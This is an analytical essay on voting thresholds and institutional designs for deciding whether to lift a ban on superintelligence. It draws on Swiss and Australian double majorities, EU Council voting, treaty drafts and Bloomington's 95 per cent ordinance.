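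The Swiss also disagree about when to require a double majority. On 30 September 2026 the Council of States, the smaller house, voted 23 to 17 to require one for a new package of treaties with the European Union, according to cash's *EU-Paket soll laut Ständerat Volk und Ständen vorgelegt werden*. Supporters said the package would change the legal order so deeply that the cantons should have a say. Daniel Jositsch, a member from Zurich, called the plan a boyish trick to sink the treaties. The government wanted a simple majority, as for earlier agreements with the EU, and the foreign ministry (EDA) points out that 75.3 per cent of voters rejected a wider requirement for treaty referendums in 2012. The decision then passed to the National Council. Because both sides can guess which rule would help them, neither can easily present its choice as neutral. A country would probably have the same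 dispute if it waited until just before a vote on superintelligence to decide whether to require a majority of its regions.

### Australia's section 128

Section 128 of the Australian constitution requires an amendment to win a majority of all electors voting and a majority of the states, which means at least four of the six. Tasmania counts for as much as New South Wales, which has many times more people.

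Australians have approved five of 24 proposed amendments since 1945, by Qvortrup and Trueblood's count. They reject the common explanation that the states are to blame, and cite only two proposals that won nationally but lost in the states, in 1977 and 1984. Both would have made elections to the two houses of parliament simultaneous. Most of the other failures also lost the national vote, so a simple majority rule would have stopped them too. Australia's record is therefore weak evidence that regional majorities make change impossible. But the two election proposals show that a proposal can fail in a region where it has no clear opponents, since the timing of elections threatened no state's way of life.

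### Missouri's eight districts

In a special session in 2025, Missouri's Republican legislators proposed a much stricter rule. Changes to the state constitution that citizens propose by petition need a simple majority. Amendment 4 would have required a majority in each of the state's eight congressional districts, the areas that elect members of the US House of Representatives. KCUR's *Missouri Amendment 4 would make it harder for voters to change constitution* (2026) explains that a narrow no vote in one district could have defeated a measure that well over half of Missourians supported. Amendments proposed by the legislature would still have needed only a simple majority.

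No other state has a standard as high as the one proposed in Missouri, according to KIRO 7's *Missouri proposal would create nation's toughest standard for citizen-led constitutional amendments*. Under it, four initiatives that voters passed between 2020 and 2024 with 53 per cent or less of the vote would have failed. They concerned abortion rights, marijuana, sports betting and health insurance for people on low incomes.

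The argument for the amendment resembled the Statement on Superintelligence's demand for buy-in. KCUR's *Missouri Amendment 4 faces strong pushback over restrictions to changing the constitution* (2026) reports that the amendment's backers said a statewide majority did not require buy-in from rural areas. Ed Lewis, the sponsor, said that winning half the vote in every district was "not a difficult barrier for anything that has a consensus".

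Whether he was right depends on how much the districts differ. In the Swiss vote of 2020, the least favourable cantons were about 19 points below the national result. If opinion varied that much between districts, a proposal would need about 69 per cent statewide to win every district. A district rule can therefore be as demanding as a two-thirds supermajority.

State Representative Kathy Steinhoff, an opponent quoted in Ballotpedia's *Missouri Amendment 4*, warned that petitioners would have to persuade people everywhere while the other side could spend all its money in one district. The attention that small cantons received in the Swiss campaign of 2020 suggests that this worry is realistic even when no single region has a veto.

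Missourians rejected Amendment 4 on 4 August 2026. The no side had 81.7 per cent in the early count in KBIA's *Missouri voters reject Amendment 4* (2026) and 82.5 per cent in the unofficial results in KSHB's *Missouri voters say no to constitutional amendment on state's initiative petition process*. The defeat does not show that voters would refuse every regional rule, because the rejected version held citizens to a stricter standard than politicians, and legislators had earlier considered requiring majorities in only five of the eight districts.

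Missouri also shows a weakness of counting votes by electoral district, since politicians can redraw the districts. In 2025 the legislature adopted a new congressional map that would have favoured Republicans. Voters struck it down in November 2026, but Republicans were considering redrawing the map again before 2028, according to KCUR's *Missouri voters gave 2 big wins to direct democracy* (2026). If Amendment 4 had passed, whoever drew the map could have created a district likely to vote no. A superintelligence law that counted regions would need units whose borders neither side could move, such as cantons or states.

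### How few votes can block a proposal

In the running example, the ban would stay in place if just over 1.5 million people voted no in each of ten of the 20 regions, because the yes side could then win at most ten regions, one short of a majority. These opponents would total just over 15 million, about a quarter of all voters. If everyone else voted yes, the proposal would fail with almost 75 per cent support.

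The smallest blocking group changes with the number and size of the units. The table assumes 60 million votes throughout.

| Rule | Smallest no vote that can block | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 30 million | 50% |
| Two-thirds supermajority | Just over 20 million | 33% |
| 20 equal regions, with two-thirds of them needed to block | Just over 21 million, in 14 regions | 35% |
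| 20 equal regions, with a majority needed to approve | Just over 15 million, in ten regions | 25% |
| Six equal states, with four needed to approve | Just over 15 million, in three states | 25% |
| Ten regions casting 5 million votes each and ten casting 1 million, with a majority needed to approve | Just over 5 million, in the ten small regions | 8% |
| Eight equal districts, with all eight needed to approve | Just over 3.75 million, in one district | 6% |

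These are extreme cases, because they require opponents to win their regions by a handful of votes and have no support anywhere else. A more plausible case is a split between city and countryside. If eight regions voted 72 per cent yes and the other twelve voted 45 per cent yes, the proposal would win almost 56 per cent of the national vote but lose by eight regions to twelve.

A double majority can also be very easy to satisfy. If 51 per cent of voters in every region wanted to lift the ban, the proposal would win all 20 regions. Yet a proposal with 70 per cent support could fail if that support were unevenly spread. The rule measures how widespread support is but indicates little about how strong it is, and the Statement calls for strong buy-in.

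A law can require majorities of both people and regions. In 2005 British Columbia required a proposal for electoral reform to win 60 per cent of the vote in the province and a majority in 60 per cent of its constituencies. The proposal failed with 57 per cent of the vote.

The double majority is also harder to defend as treating voters equally. In the terms of May's theorem, a two-thirds rule breaks neutrality between the options but keeps anonymity among voters, while a double majority breaks both. Moving a few thousand yes voters from a region where yes wins easily to one where it narrowly loses could change the result without changing the national total. Defenders of supermajorities reply to Schwartzberg that everyone still has one vote, but this is less convincing when a vote in one place can count as much as 44 in another.

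### What regional majorities are for

The usual reason for accepting this inequality is that a minority concentrated in one region may repeatedly lose national votes. When the Swiss adopted the cantonal majority in 1848, it balanced Catholic and Protestant regions. In the 2022 debate, its defenders conceded that this balance no longer needed protecting, but argued that small cantons still did.

Qvortrup and Trueblood recommend separate majorities for deeply divided societies. They cite the Northern Irish peace agreement, which won majorities in both Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, and contrast it with Cyprus, where the process failed because acceptance was not equal in the two communities.

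Regional majorities protect a minority well only if it wants to keep things as they are. In the 2020 Swiss vote, the mainly French-speaking cantons of Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Jura voted yes, as did Italian-speaking Ticino. These language minorities were on the winning side of the popular vote but lost because of a rule that is supposed to protect minorities. Supporters of the Greens' reform complained that the rule disadvantages the French- and Italian-speaking cantons in general. Rural voters can feel outvoted too. When the population cap failed in June 2026, Marcel Dettling, the president of the right-wing Swiss People's Party, complained that the cities were simply wiping out the countryside. The cantonal count could not have helped him, because a proposal that loses the popular vote fails however the cantons vote.

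Regional majorities can also be evidence that support is widespread. If most yes votes on superintelligence came from the capital and a few cities with AI companies, people elsewhere might reasonably say that the country had not agreed. But people outside the winning group might say the same of a vote carried by the young, the rich or the supporters of one party, and a count by region would show those divisions only if the groups lived in different places.

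### Do the risks follow regional lines?

The argument for protecting territorial minorities applies poorly to superintelligence. The outcome critics fear most, a system that humans can no longer control, would endanger every region at once. People in small regions would have no more to lose than people in large ones, so it is hard to see why their votes should count for more.

Some effects would be local. Regions with large data centres have to share their electricity and water with them, regions where AI companies are based gain jobs and tax revenue, and regions that depend on office work might lose jobs before farming regions did. It is unclear whether local interests like these affected Switzerland's 2020 vote on stricter liability for business. Only 35 per cent supported it in the canton of Zug, home to many commodity companies, but support was even lower in Schwyz and Nidwalden.

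For effects like these, a local power is a better remedy than a regional count in a national vote. A region could have a veto over data centres on its own territory, much as Schwartzberg suggests giving an Indigenous group a veto over water. Under a double majority, ten regions with no data centres could keep the ban for everyone, while a region with many of them would have no veto.

There is also little evidence so far that opinion on AI varies much from place to place. In the Public First poll, support for a pause varied by less than six points across six countries. If a country's regions differed as little, the popular and regional counts would rarely give different results unless the national vote was close, as it was in Switzerland in 2020. The double majority would then do little harm but also add little to a supermajority, which already prevents narrow wins.

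The rule matters more if a country has no ban and votes on introducing one. AI companies could then block the ban by winning only half of the regions, and could concentrate their spending on those that were cheapest to reach or most dependent on the companies' jobs. A legislature that wanted to make a ban difficult to lift would therefore have to specify that the regional count did not apply to introducing one.

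### Age groups and other units

Age might divide voters on superintelligence more than geography does. Young people would live longer with the result, while older people might gain more from rapid medical progress. Strasser reports that in a survey on the 2020 Swiss vote, younger people were more likely than older people to have voted yes, and women were more likely than men.

A law could require a majority in each of several age groups. If voters under 35 cast 12 million of the 60 million votes, just over 6 million of them, about a tenth of all voters, could keep the ban.

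Under such a rule, officials would have to give each age group its own ballot papers or boxes, which in a small village could reveal how the few young residents had voted. The age boundaries would also be arbitrary, unlike the long-standing borders of cantons. Nothing makes 35 a better dividing line than 30 or 40, and campaigners would favour whichever line helped them.

The young are also not a lasting minority the way a language group is, since most of them eventually join the older groups. One could reply that people born in the same decade remain a group for life and would live with an irreversible decision for longer than their grandparents would. But this argument applies even more to children and to people not yet born, who cannot vote under any of these rules. A majority among voters under 35 would be only a rough substitute for their consent.

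Counting groups separately also raises the question of which groups should get their own count. Qvortrup and Trueblood admit that their idea of equal standing might seem to justify John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century proposal to give better-educated people more votes. They reply that a group should get special protection only when the change threatens its own rights or role. Graduates would qualify, for example, if the vote were about limiting graduates' rights. Superintelligence could threaten almost anyone's work or life, so this test doesn't single out any group.

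By the same test, AI researchers would get no separate count in a referendum. The Statement still gives scientists a veto, because it requires their consensus on safety as well as public buy-in. This is a kind of double majority, with experts as one of the two units. It is easier to defend than Mill's plan because scientists would judge whether the system is safe and controllable, which is a factual question, and would get no extra votes on whether the public should want it.

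The national border is the only territorial line that clearly separates people who could vote on superintelligence from others who would bear the risk. If the country in the running example lifted its ban with the agreement of all 20 regions, foreigners would still be exposed to a dangerous system without having had a say. A rule could take account of them only by counting countries, as the EU does when ministers from its member states vote.

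## Qualified majorities of states

In the Council of the European Union, one minister from each of the 27 member states votes, and the main voting rule counts both states and people. It resembles the Swiss and Australian double majorities, except that only ministers vote, and each minister's vote counts for a whole country.

### The rule in the EU Council

The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* describes two conditions for passing a proposal. At least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of the 27) must vote in favour, and those states must contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a no vote. About 80 per cent of EU laws pass by qualified majority, usually with the agreement of the directly elected European Parliament.

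States with more than 35 per cent of the population between them can therefore block a proposal, but only if there are at least four of them. This minimum stops a few of the most populous states from blocking everyone else, according to the Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers*.

Suppose the EU had banned superintelligence and the Council was voting on whether to lift the ban. The yes side would normally need states with 65% of the EU's population, or about 293 million of its 450 million people. Germany, France and Italy together have about 211 million. If those three voted no and everyone else voted yes, the ban would end, even though the yes states contain barely half of the population, because a blocking minority must include at least four states. If Malta, with just over half a million people, also voted no, the ban would stay.

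| States voting yes | Number | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except Germany, France and Italy | 24 | About 53% | Ban ends |
| All except Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 23 | About 53% | Ban stays |
| The five largest and the ten smallest | 15 | Just over 70% | Ban ends |
| The 14 largest | 14 | About 90% | Ban stays |

In the last row, 13 small states with a tenth of the EU's people keep the ban in place.

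A stricter rule applies when the proposal does not come from the European Commission, the EU's executive, or from the EU's foreign policy chief. Article 238 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) then requires 72 per cent of the states, or 20 of the 27, to vote in favour. The eight smallest states, with about 3 per cent of the EU's population, could block such a proposal. A superintelligence treaty could similarly set a lower threshold when an independent scientific body recommends lifting the ban.

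The Council of the European Union's *Voting system* says that each state has a veto in a limited number of sensitive areas, including taxation, most foreign policy and the admission of new members. Under Article 238, however, abstaining does not prevent a unanimous decision. An abstention therefore helps to block a proposal under a qualified majority but not under unanimity. If a unanimity rule for superintelligence were meant to get every country's consent, the treaty would have to require each country to vote yes.

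It is unclear which rule would cover superintelligence. The EU regulates AI products by qualified majority, but its treaties leave national security to the member states, and a government could argue that a system able to defeat an army is a matter of national security.

Opponents who are too few to block a decision can sometimes delay it. If they have at least 55 per cent of the states or population needed to block, they can ask the Council to postpone the decision and look for a solution, according to EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote*. States with about 19 per cent of the EU's population can make this request, but a simple majority can overrule them, according to Transport & Environment's *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster*.

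### Population and voting power

The population condition is supposed to reflect the principle "one citizen - one vote", according to *New method of calculating a qualified majority*, a paper from Germany's statistics office, Destatis. But a state's share of the population is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose three countries have 49, 49 and 2 million people, and a proposal needs the support of countries with more than half of the total population. Any two countries can pass it, so the smallest has as much influence as the others. If the threshold is two-thirds, a proposal passes only if both large countries support it, so the smallest has no influence.

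Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, developed a measure of this influence in 1946. He defined a country's power as the chance that its vote decides the result, if every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely. He then asked how much power each country should have for all citizens to have equal influence, including through the choice of their own government.

In a country with *N* voters who each choose independently, as if by tossing a coin, the chance that one person's vote breaks a tie is about √(2/(π*N*)). This is about 1 in 1,250 with one million voters and 1 in 12,500 with 100 million. A voter in the larger country has a tenth as much influence over the government, so that government needs ten times as much power in the international vote for voters in both countries to have equal influence. If power were proportional to population, it would have 100 times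 as much. Penrose concluded that a country's power should be proportional to the square root of its population.

Giving each country votes equal to the square root of its population does not guarantee it power in the same proportion, because power also depends on the threshold. In *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, Słomczyński and Życzkowski calculated each country's power under different thresholds, using the 2003 populations of the 25 countries then in or about to join the EU. With a threshold of about 62 per cent of the weighted votes, every country's power was almost exactly in proportion to its votes. Adding Romania and Bulgaria lowered the best threshold to 61.4 per cent.

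They also compared this system with the 55 and 65 per cent rule, which was then only a proposal. The table gives their results for four of the 27 countries. The 27 included the UK but not yet Croatia.

| Country | Share of population | Power under the 55 and 65 per cent rule | Power under the square-root system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 17.0% | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| Poland | 7.9% | 5.9% | 6.5% |
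| Netherlands | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Malta | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The EU's rule favours the largest countries, through the population count, and the smallest, through the count of states, and it disadvantages medium-sized countries. Poland and Spain, which would have had more power under the previous system, were the main opponents of the change.

Słomczyński and Życzkowski chose the 62 per cent threshold to equalise citizens' influence, not to make approval more cautious. The threshold falls as more countries join, from an average of 66 per cent with ten members to about 61 per cent with 26, and it would approach one half in a very large body. A worldwide vote on superintelligence that used their system would therefore need a separate argument for a high threshold.

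The square root rule also depends on people voting independently. If a scandal or a frightening accident moves a whole country at once, so that every split of the vote is equally likely, the chance of a tie falls to about 1 in *N*. A country's power should then be proportional to its population. Opinion on superintelligence would probably move this way, because people everywhere would be reacting to the same few events.

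### Counting the states that matter most

A worldwide version of the EU's rule would give little weight to some of the countries that could build superintelligence. The US, for example, has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so other countries could easily outvote it. But they would struggle to stop it from leaving the treaty.

Climate treaties handle a similar problem by counting emissions. The Paris Agreement of 2015 could come into force only after at least 55 parties, responsible for at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. Without the emissions condition, 55 countries with little industry could have brought the treaty into force with almost no effect on emissions. Enough parties joined to meet both conditions within a year.

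The same design can give one country great bargaining power. The earlier Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by developed countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the US, with more than a third of the total, refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. It came into force only in 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a stricter design, requiring ratification by 44 listed states with nuclear technology. More than 25 years later it was still not in force because several of them, including the US, had not ratified it.

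A treaty on superintelligence could count advanced computer chips instead of emissions. If one country had half of the world's advanced chips, a ban that needed countries with 55 per cent of them could not start without that country. That would be sensible, because a ban that left out the leading developer would achieve little.

Using the same count of chips to end the ban would be a mistake. The two countries with 70 per cent of the chips would easily meet the threshold, and they have the most to gain from building superintelligence. People elsewhere would face the danger with no weight in the vote. A country's share of chips is relevant to whether a ban needs its cooperation, but not to whether its people should have to consent before a government exposes them to a risk. A treaty could therefore set the threshold for starting the ban by share of chips and the threshold for ending it by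 share of population.

### Who would lift an international halt

The most detailed draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe what the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence might look like in practice. Countries would ban training AI systems with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American House bill's definition of advanced AI. They would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer.

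An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It could admit other countries, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the US and China as "initially and perhaps ultimately" its only members. The Council would act by consensus, and only it could amend the agreement, though other countries could suggest amendments. The US and China have only about a fifth of the world's people, but if they agreed to lift the halt, no other government could vote against it.

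Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where the power lies, and that the agreement is easier to adapt if few countries have to approve a change. The consensus requirement also protects the halt if one government changes its mind. But one government could also veto tighter rules. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower the computing limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

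Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, and the research restrictions might not stop this entirely. One member's veto could therefore weaken the ban without anyone voting to weaken it.

The default is also different for exemptions. The technical body could authorise specific activities it considered safe, including training above the limit, unless a Council member vetoed them, so not objecting would have the same effect as agreeing.

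A country could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes.

Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for ending the halt, including a research field with years of success in making AI follow human intentions, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project. World leaders might add others, such as measures against unemployment or the concentration of power. The list does not include public buy-in, and the articles on the Council, amendments and withdrawal do not provide for a public vote. The draft therefore covers the Statement's scientific condition fairly fully but does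 not address its public condition.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related proposal, has a broader council. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a worldwide halt. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the parties would elect ten more members for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. Exemptions for particular activities would need approval from two-thirds of the council.

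Changing the treaty's articles would be much harder. One-third of the parties would have to support considering an amendment, and a single country could then defeat it. If the council recommended the amendment, it would pass unless a country rejected it within 90 days.

Yet the council could change the computing limits by a simple majority. Its quorum is ten of 15 members, so six votes could be enough if only ten attended. Six governments could not repeal the ban on superintelligence, but they could raise the computing limit that keeps developers well short of building it. A lenient rule for changing a treaty's technical limits therefore weakens a strict rule for changing its main prohibition.

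*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an earlier version with the same limit of 10²⁴ operations. It would come into force once any two countries had ratified it. A future international agency could lift the limit if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. The draft does not specify the agency's members or voting rules, and only commits countries to negotiate its creation in good faith. A separate clause bans superintelligence, and the draft does not state that the agency could lift this ban.

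| Draft | Who could change the computing limits | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The Executive Council, at first the US and China | Consensus |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | A council of 15 states | Majority of those voting |
| Miotti | A future agency | Not specified |

ControlAI's draft doesn't say how a ban on development could be lifted. Such gaps are understandable, since the drafters mainly wanted to stop development quickly, but negotiators would then choose the voting rule already knowing which governments wanted to build superintelligence.

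### Whether governments speak for their publics

Even a well-designed vote of states counts the votes of ministers, not citizens. Suppose governments representing exactly 65 per cent of the EU's people vote to lift a ban. If 45 per cent of the public in those countries and 25 per cent in the others agree, the proposal passes with the support of 38 per cent of the EU's people. This can happen because the Council's rule counts a country's whole population towards its government's vote, including people who voted against that government.

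The history of the EU's qualified majority rule shows how large the gap between governments and their publics can be. The rule was part of the proposed EU constitution, which the governments of all 25 member states signed in October 2004. The next year, almost 55 per cent of French voters and more than 61 per cent of Dutch voters rejected the constitution in referendums. Governments then put the same rule into the Lisbon Treaty, which France and the Netherlands ratified through their parliaments. The voters may have objected to other parts of the constitution, but the French and Dutch governments had clearly misjudged what their publics would accept.

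There are signs of a similar gap on AI. Just over half of British respondents in the Public First poll chose a pause, though the question was about AI in general, and their government did not support Sobel's bill. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, so its agreement to lift a halt would not be evidence of public support.

Governments have some advantages over voters in a referendum. They can study secret test results, bargain over safeguards and demand changes to a proposal before agreeing. Parliaments can also hold them to account for their votes. Danish ministers must present their negotiating position to a parliamentary committee before important EU decisions, and cannot go ahead if a majority opposes it. A superintelligence treaty could require every government to get its parliament's approval in public before voting to end the ban.

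A stronger version would let a government vote yes only after its citizens had approved in a referendum. The referendums would establish public consent within each country, and the international rule would set how many countries had to approve. Under MIRI's proposed Council, both the US and China would have to hold a free national referendum. The US has no procedure for holding one, and China has never held one.

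## Near-unanimity and the Bloomington ordinance

A referendum in every country would still let majorities decide for the people they outvote. Even under a two-thirds rule, a majority in the running example could overrule 20 million people, and an unsafe system could kill all of them. Anyone who thinks a majority has no right to do this will want a threshold close to unanimity. In October 2026 a councillor in Bloomington, Indiana, proposed a city ban on superintelligence that a public vote could end only if more than 95 per cent of registered voters said yes.

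### Consent to a risk of death

The argument for unanimity is that building superintelligence exposes everyone to a risk of death, that it is wrong to expose people to such a risk without their consent, and that nobody can consent for another competent adult. If all of this is true, 59 million yes votes do not make it right to impose the risk on the million people who voted no.

Medical research already requires the consent of every participant. If a doctor wants to test a risky drug on 100 patients and only 95 agree, the doctor can treat those 95 and leave the others alone. This is impossible with superintelligence, because a system that escaped control would also endanger the people who had refused, so the only way to respect their refusal is not to build it.

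Democracies have not applied this principle to every decision that might kill people. In August 1941, four months before the United States entered the Second World War, the House of Representatives voted 203 to 202 to extend the service of conscripted soldiers. A defender of the consent argument can reply that only a threat to the whole nation justifies conscription. But supporters of superintelligence may argue that a hostile country building it first would be such a threat, so an exception for national emergencies could defeat the rule.

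Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly cause human extinction, argues that people cannot give informed consent to a system whose behaviour nobody can explain or predict, because they don't know what they are agreeing to. On this view, even a unanimous yes vote would not count as informed consent until scientists understood the system. That is a reason to hold any public vote after the scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

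### Everyday risks

The standard objection is that a right not to face any risk without consenting would forbid ordinary activities. Someone driving to buy bread creates a tiny risk of death for every pedestrian on the way without asking them. Pilots do the same to people living under flight paths. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asking how small a chance of harm must be before it no longer violates the right not to be harmed, if people have such a right.

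The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, benefit from other people's driving because lorries stock their shops and ambulances collect them when they are ill. Hansson's test does not require unanimity. A company that kept the profits of superintelligence while exposing everyone to the danger would struggle to pass it. A public project that distributed the gains might pass if the risk were small enough.

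Supporters of the consent argument reply that extinction is a different kind of harm from a road accident. Society survives road deaths and can compensate the families, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid, and future generations would never exist. This is a strong reason for caution but a weaker one for giving each person a veto, because it depends on adding up the losses of billions of people, while the consent argument is about what others may do to one person. A two-thirds rule could also reflect the view that a very large loss calls for extra care.

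The size of the risk matters more to the individual. Risk analysts call a one-in-a-million chance of death a micromort, roughly the risk of driving a few hundred kilometres. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, which is more than 100,000 micromorts. In ordinary life, nobody may impose a 10 per cent risk of death on a stranger, however useful the activity. The consent argument is therefore strong if Hubinger is right, but weak if scientists can reduce the risk to that of a long drive.

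### Buchanan and Tullock's two costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock arrived at the unanimity rule through a different argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule self-interested people would choose for a group's future decisions, and argued that such people would weigh two costs.

External costs are what a person expects to lose through decisions that others make. They are highest if any one member can act for the whole group. They fall as a decision needs more people's agreement, and reach zero under unanimity, because everyone can then veto whatever would hurt them. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number of people who must agree, steeply so near unanimity, when almost everyone's agreement is essential. The best rule has the lowest sum of the two costs.

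Buchanan and Tullock drew these costs as curves without formulas, but two simple formulas produce curves of the right shape. Let *u* be the largest share of the group that the rule can overrule, so *u* is one half under simple majority and zero under unanimity. Let external costs be *E* × *u* and decision costs be *D*/*u*. The total is lowest when *u* = √(*D*/*E*), so the best threshold depends only on the ratio of *E* to *D*.

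| External costs (*E*) as a multiple of decision costs (*D*) | Share the rule can overrule | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | Simple majority |
| 9 | 33% | Two-thirds |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 400 | 5% | 95% |

Under these formulas, the stakes must be 44 times as high to justify a 95 per cent threshold as to justify a two-thirds one. Someone who thinks a wrong decision could kill everyone would readily accept that they are. The exact figures depend on the formulas, but Buchanan and Tullock reached the same general conclusion, that people would want stricter rules for decisions that could harm them badly, such as those affecting basic rights, and looser rules for routine business.

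Unanimity is the benchmark in this account because it is the only rule under which every approved proposal leaves everyone better off, or at least no worse off, in their own judgement. People accept less only because unanimous agreement is hard to reach, and simple majority has no special status. Buchanan and Tullock also wanted people to choose the rule itself unanimously. If all 100 million eligible voters in the running example agreed in advance to a two-thirds rule, those who later lost would have consented to the procedure, though not to the result. This consent would always be hypothetical, because no country of that size could get everyone to agree.

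Douglas Rae criticised the unanimity benchmark in 1975, arguing that people can suffer from a group's failure to act as well as from its actions. If a factory pollutes a river and the town needs unanimity to stop it, the factory's owner can veto the remedy. Similarly, if a country had no ban on superintelligence and required unanimity to introduce one, any AI executive could veto it, and everyone else would face the risk without consenting to it. The consent argument can therefore support unanimity only for lifting a ban.

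### Holdouts

Unanimity also tempts people to withhold agreement until they are paid for it. Suppose 100 landowners must all approve a road that would benefit each of them by €1,000. One owner can refuse unless the others pay him, and the other 99 would still gain by paying him any total below €99,000. If several owners try this at once, the road may never get built, although everyone wants it.

Near-unanimous agreement does not settle a matter if a contract lets the last few refuse. By 2010 about 93 per cent of Argentina's defaulted debt had been exchanged for new bonds worth much less. Some of the remaining creditors sued for full payment, and in 2016 Argentina settled with them on far better terms. By then governments had begun writing clauses into their bonds that let a large majority of creditors, often 75 per cent, bind the rest.

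Holdouts can also work for outsiders. From 1652 a single deputy in the Polish parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Only one session passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763. Russia and Prussia bribed deputies to use the veto because they wanted a weak neighbour. A foreign government building its own superintelligence might likewise pay holdouts to keep another country's ban in place.

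A secret ballot removes part of this problem, because individual voters cannot sell their refusal if nobody can check how they voted. An organisation with loyal followers could still bargain. If a proposal needed 95 per cent of 60 million votes, a party or church that controlled just over 3 million could demand a tax exemption or some other unrelated favour for its support. Under a two-thirds rule it would need to control just over 20 million. A threshold close to unanimity protects people who sincerely fear superintelligence, but it also lets small organised groups demand favours in return for their votes.

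### Ordinance 2026-29

In June 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 9–0 for a resolution by councilmember Dave Rollo, *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (City of Bloomington, 2026). It called for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence until the technology was guaranteed to fit human values and well-being. The resolution cites the Statement on Superintelligence but includes no penalties and no condition about public support.

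Rollo then wrote Ordinance 2026-29, which would ban anyone from distributing or deploying superintelligence within the city, even if a company's servers were elsewhere. Violators could face civil penalties or referral to the county prosecutor, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute was among the expert witnesses, according to a supporter's post quoted by RedState (2026), a conservative site that opposes the ban.

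The ordinance as introduced put numbers on the Statement's two conditions. Scientists first had to agree with 99.9999 per cent certainty that superintelligence was safe, and then more than 95 per cent of registered voters had to vote yes. RedState reports that a suitable state law could also end the ban.

The scientific condition would leave a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, or about one micromort for each resident. The consent argument would be weakest once scientists had met this condition, yet the ordinance would still have required almost everyone to agree. A defender could say that the scientists might be wrong. In a 2010 paper on very small risks, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a calculated probability is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the reasoning contains a serious mistake, and one chance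 in 100 that such a mistake leads to disaster, the risk is at least one in 100,000, ten times the ordinance's limit. That is a good reason to have independent teams check the work, but not to raise the voting threshold, which would not find the mistake.

### Why a unanimous yes could fail

The clause amounts to an approval quorum of 95 per cent. If the 100 million eligible voters in the running example are all registered, more than 95 million must vote yes. At the usual turnout of 60 million, the proposal would fall 35 million votes short even if nobody voted against it. At a turnout of 96 million it would need 99 per cent of the vote, and at 95 million or below it could not pass.

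Even the most one-sided referendums rarely reach this standard.

| Referendum | Yes share of the vote | Turnout | Yes votes as a share of registered voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1905: ending the union with Sweden | 99.95% | About 85% | About 85% |
| Falkland Islands, 2013: remaining a British territory | 99.8% | About 92% | About 92% |
| South Sudan, 2011: independence | 98.8% | About 98% | About 96% |

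Only South Sudan's vote would have passed. Officials there had compiled the register a few weeks earlier for that referendum alone, so most people on it had signed up in order to vote. Compulsory voting would not be enough elsewhere, since it produced a turnout of only about 90 per cent in Australia's 2023 referendum.

American voter registers make the threshold even harder to meet. When a voter seems to have moved away, federal law generally requires officials to send a notice and then wait for two federal general elections before removing the name. In a university city, the register will therefore include many students who have left. If one name in 20 belonged to someone who had moved or died, the proposal would fail even if every remaining voter voted yes.

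A small share of people also give unexpected answers. In a 2013 survey by the American firm Public Policy Polling, 4 per cent of respondents said that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world. Some of them were probably joking or had misheard, but jokes and mistakes count in a referendum too. A rule that allows only 5 per cent for dissent, abstention and error combined leaves very little room for people with real objections. If turnout were below 95 per cent, the proposal would fail even if nobody voted against it.

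### The amendments, the vote and the veto

The council amended the ordinance before passing it, and reports conflict on whether the 95 per cent clause survived. Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* reports that the council removed it, along with possible fines for users. RedState describes the clause as part of the ordinance that passed.

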